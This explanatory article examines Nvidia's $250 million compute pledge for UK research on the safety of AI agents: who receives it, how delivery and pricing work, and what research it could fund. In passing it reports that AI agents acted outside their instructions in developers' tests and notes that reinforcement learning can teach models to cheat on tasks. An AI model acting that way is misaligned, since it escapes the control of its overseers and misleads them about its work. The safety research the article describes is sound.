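# Nvidia's $250 million computing pledge to UK AI safety research: who receives it and what the research involves

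## The pledge and its background

On 14 October 2026 the American chip company Nvidia pledged to give UK researchers access to computing worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. The pledge covers research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Nvidia intends most of the computing for the wider UK research community and a portion for BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford; SOFAIR, a laboratory led by University College London (UCL); and Imperial College London. Companies that rent out Nvidia chips from data centres in Britain will provide the computing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the pledge, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed it the same day.

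The researchers will receive computing time. No money goes to the universities, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) made clear, although many headlines suggest otherwise. The agency report in Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), for instance, also calls the computing "funding". The pledge is an in-kind donation, a gift of services with a money value attached, so a laboratory cannot spend it on salaries or its own chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, pointed out that Nvidia still had to choose the providers and agree terms with them, so $250 million is the company's valuation of the gift, not a price anyone has paid.

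Press coverage also contains two smaller errors. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, an article for Imperial's student newspaper *Felix*, dates the announcement to 15 October. But Dina's article was already out on the morning of the 14th, and International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) places the announcement in London on that day, a Wednesday. The International Business Times UK article correctly gives the amount in dollars in its headline, but its summary line puts the gift at £250 million. The gift is worth about £186 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published later that month.

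### Compute and the models that use it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models. A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters, and large models have many billions of them. During training, software feeds the model huge quantities of text or other data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the finished model takes about two. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token it writes.

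Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do many simple operations at once. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of the chips that train and run AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). Researchers measure their use of these chips in GPU-hours, so eight GPUs running for a day equal 192 GPU-hours.

Safety research uses compute even when nobody trains a new model. A model may respond differently each time it attempts the same task, so researchers have to repeat a test to learn how often the model misbehaves, and measuring rare misbehaviour takes a great many repetitions. If a test has 200 tasks, each task takes an agent 100 steps, and the researcher runs every task ten times, the test requires 200,000 calls to the model. Comparing the model with and without a protective measure doubles that number. Koopman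 (2026) noted in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that resources on the scale of Nvidia's pledge would be difficult to fund publicly.

GPU time is more useful for studying open-weight models than closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on rented chips, retrain it, or watch the numbers inside it change as it runs. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and outsiders send requests to the developer's service and get answers. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American AI companies, are closed.

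Donated GPU-hours are directly useful for work on open-weight models but much less useful for testing closed ones, which outsiders cannot load onto borrowed chips. For closed models, the equivalent donation is credit to use them through the developer. When the UK government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab ten days after Nvidia's pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

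### Agents, evaluations and safeguards

Nvidia's phrase "agentic safety" covers research on keeping AI agents within what their users and operators intend. An agent is roughly a model in a loop. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a fault in a program reads the files, issues a command and uses the output to choose the next one, perhaps for hours. A person can ignore a chatbot's mistaken text, but by the time anyone notices an agent's mistake, it may have deleted a file, sent a message or logged in to a computer it had no permission to use.

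The pledge focused on agents because of events earlier in 2026. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed unwanted behavior by AI agents, some of which had acted outside their instructions during the companies' own tests. A series of cyberattacks by agents had kept the dangers of AI in the news for months, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung* (2026), and about 300 experts had signed an open letter asking for stricter, internationally coordinated regulation.

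Much of the relevant research consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to break into a computer but never try. A researcher typically evaluates an agent by giving it a task in a controlled environment, such as an imitation of a company's network, recording every action, and scoring the record by a rule chosen in advance. The results hold for that environment, and it is often hard to determine whether they also apply to the open internet.

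A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour or misuse. Some safeguards are inside the model, for example when a developer trains it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others surround it, such as a filter on what the agent may send out, a sealed environment with no internet access, or a second model that monitors the first. Huang favours this last kind. In a London interview on the day of the pledge, carried by The Straits Times, he called for faster development of monitoring technologies and said that "AI is that monitor". Safeguards need their own evaluations, since a filter or monitor that works against careless misuse may fail against someone trying to get round it.

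### The AI Security Institute

Britain has no major AI developer of its own (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company). Britain's standing in the field rests largely on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it in February 2025 and increased its focus on crime and national security.

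AISI tests leading models before and after their release and informs ministers and allied governments about what the models can do. It also funds and carries out research on remedies. Its research questions include how far AI systems can help with a cyberattack, how well existing safeguards prevent misuse, and how people could keep control of a system whose aims differ somewhat from what its developers intended. It publishes much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, for other researchers to use and build on.

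In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute said it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million to distribute in grants. In a job advertisement that August, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it called itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for the institute on 24 October but did not say how many years the money would cover, so a new annual budget can't be calculated from it yet.

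Testing a model before its public release requires the developer's permission. Meese (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, writes in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* that President Trump had at one point forbidden American AI companies to have their models tested at the institute, and reversed course only in the week of Nvidia's announcement. Carrillo reported that by 22 October the institute had confirmed it would carry out pre-release tests with developers including OpenAI.

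AISI is not one of the named recipients of Nvidia's computing. It needs the computing less urgently than a university does, because it has priority access to the UK's publicly funded AI computers, a programme it values at more than £1.5 billion.

### Nvidia in Britain before the pledge

The donation came after a year in which Nvidia had made much larger commercial commitments in the UK, and after the government had already chosen BOLD and SOFAIR for public funding. The main dates are these:

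- 16 September 2025: NVIDIA (2025) announced that it would work with Microsoft and two data-centre companies, CoreWeave and Nscale, to build AI data centres in Britain by the end of 2026. City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* put the plan at £11 billion. It followed a promise of collaboration between Huang and Keir Starmer, then prime minister.
- 18–19 September 2025: Nvidia set out plans to put £2 billion into the UK's AI industry, through stakes in young companies and partnerships with venture capital firms. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025) named the self-driving vehicle developers Wayve and Oxa among the companies Huang meant to back.
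- June 2026: the UK government announced up to £60 million over six years for BOLD and SOFAIR.
- 28 September 2026: Nvidia launched a set of safeguards for AI agents.
- 9 October 2026: Nvidia committed $1 billion over five years to American science, including universities and quantum computing.
- 14 October 2026: Nvidia announced the UK pledge. Alongside it the company announced plans to buy minority stakes in five British startups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane.

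These sums should not be added together, because the data centres and company stakes are investments from which Nvidia and its partners hope to earn a return, while the October pledge is a gift of computing for research. The day before the UK announcement, Huang said in Paris that Nvidia would shortly announce $2 billion of European investments. Dina found no statement of whether the $250 million counts towards that figure.

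The September safeguards are more directly relevant to the research, because some of the work under the pledge is to use two Nvidia products for securing agents, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a runtime, the software environment in which an agent operates. Sentry is a reference design, a blueprint that others can build from. Nvidia's gift will therefore support research on its own safety tools as well as on agents in general.

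BOLD and SOFAIR were awarded public money in June, four months before Nvidia's announcement. Radar Digital noted that the donated computing adds to that money and does not replace it. Most of the research described below is work that the recipients did before October 2026 or have said they intend to do, so it would be a mistake to credit Nvidia with it.

The donation has hardly begun. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia still had to settle the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. Eight days later, according to Carrillo, Imperial had still given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit. As of early December 2026, no known paper, tool or test result credits the donated computing.

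## How the computing is to be divided and delivered

Nvidia said in the press release announcing the pledge that most of the computing is for the wider UK research community and the rest is for work involving BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London. Radar Digital noted that Nvidia did not disclose how much each laboratory would get.

If "most" means more than half, the wider community should get over $25 million of computing a year, and the named bodies would share less than $25 million. If Nvidia set aside only a tenth of the total for the named bodies, for example, they would share $5 million a year. In June the government promised BOLD and SOFAIR public money that comes to at most £10 million a year, or about $13 million. The named bodies' share of the computing could therefore be worth nearly twice that funding, or less than half of it.

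Under the reported terms, researchers outside the three named institutions get the larger share of the computing. Some coverage gives the impression that the three institutions are the main beneficiaries. The News International introduced the pledge as support for "premier British academic labs", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $250 Million UK Compute Pledge Is Also a Market-Building Move* (2026), a commentary for investors, put the three institutions at the centre of the arrangement.

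It is less clear who those researchers are. The Indian news agency ANI referred to the wider AI research community, while Radar Digital referred to the AI safety research community, which is much smaller. The difference could matter, for example, to a computer security group that knows a lot about containing hostile software but has never worked on AI safety.

The named bodies also overlap. According to Carrillo, Imperial, Oxford and UCL founded BOLD together. Imperial could therefore receive computing both through BOLD and in its own right, and UCL could receive it through both laboratories. Even if Nvidia later publishes a figure for each named body, those figures may not show how much each university gets.

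All the computing is for research on the safety and security of AI agents. According to Radar Digital, the intended work includes safeguards for agents, the safety of open models, tests of threats in controlled environments, and evaluations that other researchers can reproduce. The restriction to agent safety and security may limit how the named laboratories can use the computing. BOLD studies how AI systems can learn and adapt, and SOFAIR develops new open designs for AI models. Some of that work would make AI more capable without necessarily making it safer. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Nvidia will let the laboratories use their hours for anything in their programmes or only for the parts that concern agent safety.

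### Whether the AI Security Institute is a recipient

AISI is not a named recipient, but readers could easily think it is because the summary line on trend.at's report says Nvidia is supporting the institute. The article itself assigns AISI no computing and mentions it only as a well-regarded body in a country with a strong reputation for testing AI models. Meese, relaying Reuters, and The News International also mention AISI only to explain Britain's ambition to lead in assessing the risks of AI. The confusion probably arises because AISI is the best-known British organisation in the field and so appears in nearly every story about the pledge.

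The public statements support this. Nvidia named BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial, and Huang said the computing would help British researchers strengthen safeguards for increasingly powerful AI. Speaking for the government, Narayan called the pledge a vote of confidence in the country's AI research and said it would "help Britain's AI innovators access the resources they need". His reported remarks do not mention AISI. None of these reports quotes anyone from the institute, and AISI is not known to have said that it expects any of the computing.

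AISI could still benefit. It is a research organisation, so a broad definition of the "research community" might include it. It also funds university researchers, some of whom may apply to use Nvidia's computing for their AISI-funded work. The institute has the expertise to help choose projects, but neither Nvidia nor the government has announced any such role.

### Delivery through Nvidia Cloud Partners

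Nvidia will provide the computing through UK-based Nvidia Cloud Partners, the rental companies in its partner programme, rather than run the machines itself. A researcher using such a service typically logs in to an account over the internet, uploads a model and some data, and starts a job on one or more GPUs in the company's data centre. The company meters the time and deducts it from the researcher's allowance. Normally the researcher's university would pay. Under the pledge Nvidia will cover the cost, but it hasn't explained how it will compensate the providers.

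Nvidia left the providers, technical design and commercial terms open. A day after the announcement, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) still described the partners' names and terms as unsettled. Carrillo's article of 22 October names no provider or selection panel and gives no application deadline or start date.

Obvious candidates include Nscale and CoreWeave, which Nvidia had already chosen as partners for its British data centres. Nscale is British and CoreWeave is American, so whether both qualify depends on what "UK-based" means. Radar Digital's description, infrastructure on British territory, refers to where the machines are rather than who owns them. That would fit the way Nvidia has promoted British computing since June 2025, when Huang and Starmer declared that the UK would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Nvidia repeated the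 phrase in *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, where "sovereign" roughly means that a country has AI computing of its own. A foreign company's data centre in Britain only partly meets that standard, because the owner may also have to obey legal orders from its home government.

The location of the GPUs and the connections between them will determine which experiments are practical. An evaluation of an agent splits easily into thousands of separate runs, so the GPUs exchange little data and can be in different buildings. Retraining a large open-weight model is harder to split because many GPUs work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. They need very fast connections and usually have to be in the same data centre. If Nvidia bought only scattered spare capacity, researchers could run many evaluations but would struggle to train large models.

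Some of the research will involve agents that try to break into computers, so the researchers need to be sure that the agents can't reach other customers' machines or the open internet. Cloud companies also commonly forbid customers to run malicious software, so a standard rental contract might rule out some of the experiments Nvidia wants to support unless the providers agree to exceptions.

The commercial terms include the price at which Nvidia converts $50 million into GPU-hours, which largely determines how much computing researchers get. They also include less visible costs, such as the fees cloud companies often charge for storing data and moving it elsewhere. A project that records every action of thousands of agents needs a lot of storage. If the gift covers only GPU time, universities will have to pay for the rest. They may also need engineers to set up the software, and the gift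 will not cover the engineers' salaries.

24/7 Wall St. interprets the use of cloud partners as a way to build demand for Nvidia's products. It says the donation takes the form of credits that flow back through Nvidia's hardware business and lock the three institutions into Nvidia's tools for agent safety. The point about demand is plausible because the partners rent out Nvidia chips, and a customer who will pay for five years of computing gives them a reason to buy more. But the claim about lock-in goes further than the announced terms, since nothing reported so far would require the laboratories to use Nvidia's computing exclusively or its safety tools in every project.

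### How research computing is usually allocated

Two existing schemes show what Nvidia still has to arrange. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's pool of publicly funded AI supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is the most powerful AI supercomputer in the country. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, pays for it. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, so many British researchers will be familiar with the hardware.

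The American scheme is closer to Nvidia's pledge because it includes corporate donations. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and other federal agencies launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It combined time on government supercomputers with computing, software and models donated by companies. Nvidia promised $30 million of technology over two years, most of it computing.

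The details differ between the schemes and have changed over time, but both follow roughly these steps:

1. **Call.** The organisers announce what computing is available, what research it is for and how to apply. Some calls have a deadline, while others accept applications continuously. The NAIRR pilot began with an emphasis on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. **Eligibility.** The organisers check that the applicant may take part. AIRR mainly serves researchers at UK organisations, with some routes open to companies. The NAIRR pilot was for researchers and teachers based in the United States, chiefly at universities and non-profit organisations.
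3. **Review.** Applicants describe their experiments and estimate how many GPU-hours they need. Technical staff check that the software will run on the machine, and reviewers judge whether the research justifies the time. Small requests usually get a quick check and large ones a fuller assessment. For a research project, the NAIRR pilot asked for a proposal of about three pages.
4. **Award.** Successful applicants get a fixed amount of time on a particular system, often in GPU-hours. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours, for instance, would keep eight GPUs running day and night for a little over seven weeks.
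5. **Expiry.** The researchers have to use the time within a set period, typically some months or a year. Otherwise projects could hold on to hours that they no longer need while others wait.
6. **Reporting.** The researchers tell the organisers what they did with the computing and what came of it, and they acknowledge the scheme in their papers.

The NAIRR pilot also gives some idea of how long this takes. The NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, a little over three months after the launch. At that pace, Nvidia's first awards would come in late January 2027. But Nvidia may take longer, because it still had to choose its providers, while the American agencies already had supercomputers and experience allocating time on them. The lack of news in the first weeks is therefore not a sign that the pledge is in trouble.

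### What the pledge leaves open

The reported terms give the broad purpose and the intended community, but they settle none of the six steps. The most important open question is who will choose the projects. In the NAIRR pilot, public agencies acted as intermediaries between the donors and the researchers. Nvidia could make a similar arrangement with UKRI, which already allocates time on public supercomputers, or it could choose the projects itself. The second option might be quicker, and Nvidia's engineers could help judge whether an experiment was practical. But Nvidia would be in an awkward position if someone applied to look for weaknesses in OpenShell or Sentry, the Nvidia products that feature in the planned research, or to compare them with a competitor's products. Even if Nvidia treated such proposals fairly, researchers might avoid submitting them. An independent panel would largely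 remove that problem.

The named bodies may not have to compete for computing. Nvidia could give each a block of hours and let its leaders divide them among their own projects. Each body could then plan a year ahead what to run, but outside reviewers would not compare its projects with others that might make better use of the computing.

Eligibility rules would determine who else benefits. Narayan's phrase "AI innovators" could include companies, while most descriptions of the pledge refer to researchers. Much AI safety research takes place outside universities, in small non-profit organisations and companies, which often have less access to computing than a large university. Limiting eligibility to universities would be simple to administer but would exclude many people already doing this work. If companies could apply, Nvidia would have to decide whether they could use donated hours to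 develop products for sale.

The size of the awards also affects what research they can support. If the wider community's share were $30 million a year, Nvidia could support 100 projects with computing worth $300,000 each, or five with $6 million each. Small awards suit evaluations and studies of existing models, and they limit the loss if any one project fails. Large awards would allow a few groups to train or substantially retrain big models, which few university researchers can afford. A mixture is likely to be best, and AIRR's separate routes for requests of different sizes are one way to arrange it.

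The timing of calls also matters because AI models change quickly. With one deadline a year, a panel can compare all the proposals and pick the strongest. But a researcher who wanted to study a model released just after the deadline might have to wait more than a year, and developers would probably have replaced the model by then. Continuous applications avoid that delay for small projects.

Huang promised computing worth $50 million annually, while EconoTimes described that amount as an average over the five years. If it is a fixed yearly allowance and unused computing expires, a slow start would reduce the total that researchers can use. For example, if the first year began at the announcement and researchers got access only six months later, they might lose $25 million of computing, a tenth of the total. If unused computing carries over, they could still use all of it after a delay. Carrying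 it over would also suit new projects, which often need little computing while researchers write and test their software, then a great deal when they run the main experiments.

Lastly, Nvidia has to decide what it wants in return. The stated aim of reproducible evaluations suggests that researchers should publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, though they may not have to publish everything. A working method for making an agent attack a company's network might be dangerous to release in full, and researchers often give the developer time to fix a fault before describing it publicly. The terms would need to allow for that without letting Nvidia delay or prevent unfavourable results about its own products. They should also require a public record of which projects received computing and how much they used, so that outsiders can check whether most of the donation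 went to the wider community.

### The five start-up investments

The minority stakes that Nvidia plans to buy in five British start-ups are separate from the $250 million of computing. The start-ups' work, as EconoTimes described it, has little to do with the safety of AI agents:

- Boltz develops AI models of biological molecules.
- Foresight forecasts risks to infrastructure.
- Hiverge is building an AI tool that improves algorithms.
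- Prima Mente trains biological AI models for research on neurodegenerative diseases, the group that includes Alzheimer's.
- Riverlane works on hardware and software for correcting errors in quantum computers.

The investments look more like a continuation of the £2 billion plan for British start-ups that Nvidia announced in September 2025, though it is not clear whether the money for the five comes from that plan. The earlier plan also included computing. Saul Klein of Phoenix Court, one of the investment firms involved, said the plan would put "capital and computing power" in founders' hands. Any computing that start-ups receive under that plan is separate from the hours Nvidia has now promised to safety researchers.

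## What $50 million a year of computing buys

At the rental prices of October 2026, $50 million a year would keep roughly 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running day and night. The H100 dates from 2022 and is still a common choice for research. The number of chips depends on the rental price:

chips running all year = annual value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760)

In the week of the pledge, customers were paying about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, one H100 costs about $24,000 for the 8,760 hours in a year, and $50 million buys 18.2 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,080 chips all year. At that week's median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, across 36 listings, the same money would run about 1,620 chips.

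Newer chips cost much more, and their reported prices vary more. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian article on the GPU market, gave three early-December prices for the B200, a chip from the generation after the H100, ranging from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 in late November and the more powerful B300 at $10.85. Сизов explained that most price data come from neoclouds because the largest cloud companies do more of their business through long contracts.

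| Chip and price measure | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | 18.2 million | 2,080 |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | 14.2 million | 1,620 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index, early December | $6.62 | 7.6 million | 860 |
| B200, S&P index, early December | $8.24 | 6.1 million | 690 |
| B200, Ornn index, early December | $8.92 | 5.6 million | 640 |
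| B200, late November | $9.52 | 5.3 million | 600 |
| B300, late November | $10.85 | 4.6 million | 530 |

The H100 figures may already be a little generous, since its price was still rising in late November.

A budget that pays for fewer chips can still support as much research if those chips are faster. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At the prices in the table, it costs 2.4 to 3.5 times as much, so the H100 is slightly to considerably better value for that work. But the B200 has more than twice the memory and can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which speeds up running large models. If a job finishes in a quarter of the time on a B200, the B200 is cheaper even at $9.52.

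Idle time matters more for researchers than for companies, because researchers tend to use computing in bursts. They lose idle hours if Nvidia reserves a block of chips for them, but not if it counts only the hours they use. A laboratory that kept its reserved H100s busy 60% of the time would get 10.9 million useful hours from $50 million instead of 18.2 million, an effective price of $4.57 an hour. Sharing one block among many groups would reduce this waste, since one group can run experiments while another writes up its results.

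### How Nvidia counts the $250 million

Nvidia could value the same computing in at least three ways, and it hasn't announced which it will use. If it counts each H100-hour at the advertised $3.53, the $50 million a year would amount to 14.2 million hours, which researchers could have rented for about $39 million at the transaction price.

Discounts for long contracts widen the gap. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists January 2026 prices for H100s of $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand (with no commitment) and $1.50 to $2.05 on what appear to be one-year contracts, about a third less at the midpoint. Nvidia ought to get a good price for committing to five years of computing. If it passes the discount on, researchers will get considerably more hours than the table suggests. If it pays the contract price but values the gift at the on-demand price, it will keep the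 difference.

The third possible measure is Nvidia's own cost. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October, so its products cost it an average of about $25 per $100 of sales. Applying that ratio to the full $50 million would give $12.6 million, which is too low because the rent on a GPU also covers electricity, buildings, networking, staff and the cloud company's profit. If Nvidia paid its partners the full rent in cash, the gift would cost it close to $50 million, minus any profit on extra chips the partners bought as a result. If it supplied chips to the partners in exchange for hours, the cost would be lower. For example, if Nvidia's hardware accounted for half the rent and Nvidia provided it at cost, the gift would cost Nvidia about $31 million.

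Accounting cost also leaves out any sales Nvidia gives up. If customers are queueing for chips, Nvidia could have sold the ones it sets aside for researchers at full price, so the gift costs it much more than if those chips would otherwise stand idle. This doesn't change what a researcher can do with an hour on an H100, but it affects how generous the donation is and makes a dollar figure alone a poor basis for comparing it with a cash grant. A published allowance in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, would make that comparison much easier.

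### How a chip maker supplies rented computing

To give away rented computing, Nvidia has to rent back machines it has already sold. It has done this commercially for years. In 2025, for example, Nvidia reportedly agreed to rent about 18,000 of its own GPUs from the cloud company Lambda for $1.5 billion. It uses rented machines for its own research and for services to customers.

Nvidia also guarantees some cloud companies' income. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. Nvidia has now promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from certain neoclouds if their revenue falls short, according to Сизов, and has committed up to $118 billion more to supporting data-centre customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a higher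 total and compares Nvidia's role to that of a central bank.

If the guarantees already bound Nvidia to pay for a British partner's unrented machines, giving researchers time on them would add little to Nvidia's costs. Nothing announced so far connects the pledge to any guarantee. The donation would also hardly reduce Nvidia's exposure, since $50 million is less than 0.2% of $32 billion.

Renting computing at short-term prices for five years is expensive. Ornn, the firm behind one of the B200 indexes, calculates that a B200's rental income covers its purchase price in about nine months. At a constant price, five years' rent would cost more than six times as much as the chip. Some of that rent covers power and staff, which a university with its own machines would have to pay for separately. Renting also means the university won't be left with outdated chips in 2031, and researchers can start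 without waiting for a new building.

Nvidia's market position may make the pledge worth more than its dollar value. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's records. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, compared trying to rent a large group of connected GPUs to trying to buy drugs. A university with a grant might not have found any GPUs to rent. Nvidia decides which cloud companies get its newest chips, so its partners have a strong reason to provide computing to the researchers it supports.

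### What changing prices do to a fixed sum

The H100's rental price fell for most of the chip's life. SemiAnalysis's composite index dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, so a fixed budget bought more than twice as many hours by the end of that period. Anyone planning a five-year donation in 2025 could reasonably have expected it to buy more computing each year.

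In 2026 prices rose instead. The apparent one-year contract price for an H100 went from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. The B200's price rose much faster. The investor Tunguz noted that it went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later on Ornn's index, with jumps around the release of major AI models. By early December Ornn's figure was $8.92. A yearly $50 million would have bought 21.6 million B200-hours at the March price and 5.6 million at the December price.

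If the price stays at $2.74 per H100-hour, the pledge's five annual payments of $50 million would buy 91 million hours. They would buy 150 million if the price fell by 20% a year, and 65 million if it rose by 20% a year. Nvidia could remove this uncertainty for researchers by fixing the number of hours now, though they would then get no extra hours if prices fell. It could also review the allowance each year. The decision may not be Huang's, because Colette Kress, the finance chief, was running the company as interim chief executive by the November results.

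Rents could move in either direction. Steve Howe, head of research at the price-data firm Silicon Data, told reporters that rents had risen faster than markets predicted and that he expected this to continue. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, which may add to the pressure. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI systems speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner has large investments that depend on an AI boom, so the forecast should be discounted somewhat. At $200 an hour, though, the yearly donation would keep only 29 chips running.

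However, some investors fear that Nvidia will deliver more chips over the next few years than data centres can install. Brokers have also seen signs of spare capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Even if the rent on the newest chip stays high, each generation does more work per hour. The H100 will be about nine years old by the last year of the pledge, and few researchers are likely to still measure computing in H100-hours.

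### Comparisons of scale

The closest British comparison is the Isambard-AI supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each combining a conventional processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Running all year, they provide up to 47.7 million GPU-hours. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's donation would add the equivalent of about 38% of that each year. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, while the whole five-year pledge is valued at £186 million.

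But Isambard-AI serves the whole of British research. Hills listed some of its early projects in *The AI Makers*, including a Welsh-language model by UCL, Bangor University and Nvidia, a health model led by Imperial, and an air-pollution model from Manchester. Safety researchers have to compete with all of these. A block of computing more than a third the size of Isambard-AI, reserved for work on the safety of agents, could easily be several times what safety researchers get from the public machine.

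The donation is small compared with the government's plans. In 2025 ministers set a target of expanding public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to a level that would take roughly 100,000 chips of the kind in Isambard-AI. Nvidia's 2,080 would be about 2% of that. The whole public programme, which the AI Security Institute puts at more than £1.5 billion, is worth about eight times the pledge. Nvidia and its partners also announced a commercial data-centre plan in September 2025 that provided for up to 120,000 GPUs in Britain. If those data centres open as planned, there should be enough hardware for the partners to find 600 or so B200s.

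At the October exchange rate, $50 million is about £37 million, or 56% of the AI Security Institute's £66 million annual budget. The institute also has to pay its staff from that budget, so the donation may well exceed what many well-funded safety organisations can spend on computing. The public award to BOLD and SOFAIR is smaller still.

Leading AI developers spend far more on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on it in 2024. Nvidia's yearly donation would have covered less than three days of that. Spending has risen steeply since. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Its total revenue that quarter averaged about $53 million an hour, slightly more than it has promised British researchers per year.

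### What research the computing could pay for

Published accounts of AI research often give the GPU-hours used. Where they give only the number of arithmetic operations, dividing by the number an H100 performs in an hour gives an estimate of the GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and well-written training software achieves perhaps 40% of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. The costs below use the October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the last column assumes, unrealistically, that researchers spend the entire yearly donation on one kind of work.

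| Work | Example | GPU-hours | Cost | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | s1, 32 billion parameters | 7 | $19 | 2.6 million |
| Interpretability tools | Gemma Scope | 45,000 | $124,000 | 400 |
| Pretraining, 4 trillion tokens | A model of 7 billion parameters | 117,000 | $320,000 | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $403,000 | 124 |
| Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.46 million | $4 million | 12 |
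| Pretraining a large model | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | $7.6 million | 6 |
| Pretraining a very large model | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 30.8 million | $85 million | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually to change how it behaves. It can be cheap. Training s1, a 2025 reasoning model, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, starting from an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters and using 1,000 worked examples. Larger datasets can push the cost into thousands of dollars, but a university group can usually afford a single run already. With the donated computing, a group could fine-tune a model in 500 slightly different ways and find out which differences in the training data produce an unsafe agent.

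Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a large set of sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can study. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of the models they examine. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of data (over 20 million gigabytes), so storage fees could be a serious expense. Most interpretability studies are far smaller, and many reuse tools like Gemma Scope on one or a few GPUs.

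In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is one of the main ways developers turn a model into an agent. It can also teach a model to cheat on its tasks, so safety researchers have good reason to run it themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its existing V3 model into R1, on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. R1 mostly learned from mathematics and coding problems with short, checkable answers. Training an agent on tasks that last for hours would take more computing per attempt, and the simulated computers it works on need their own processors and memory.

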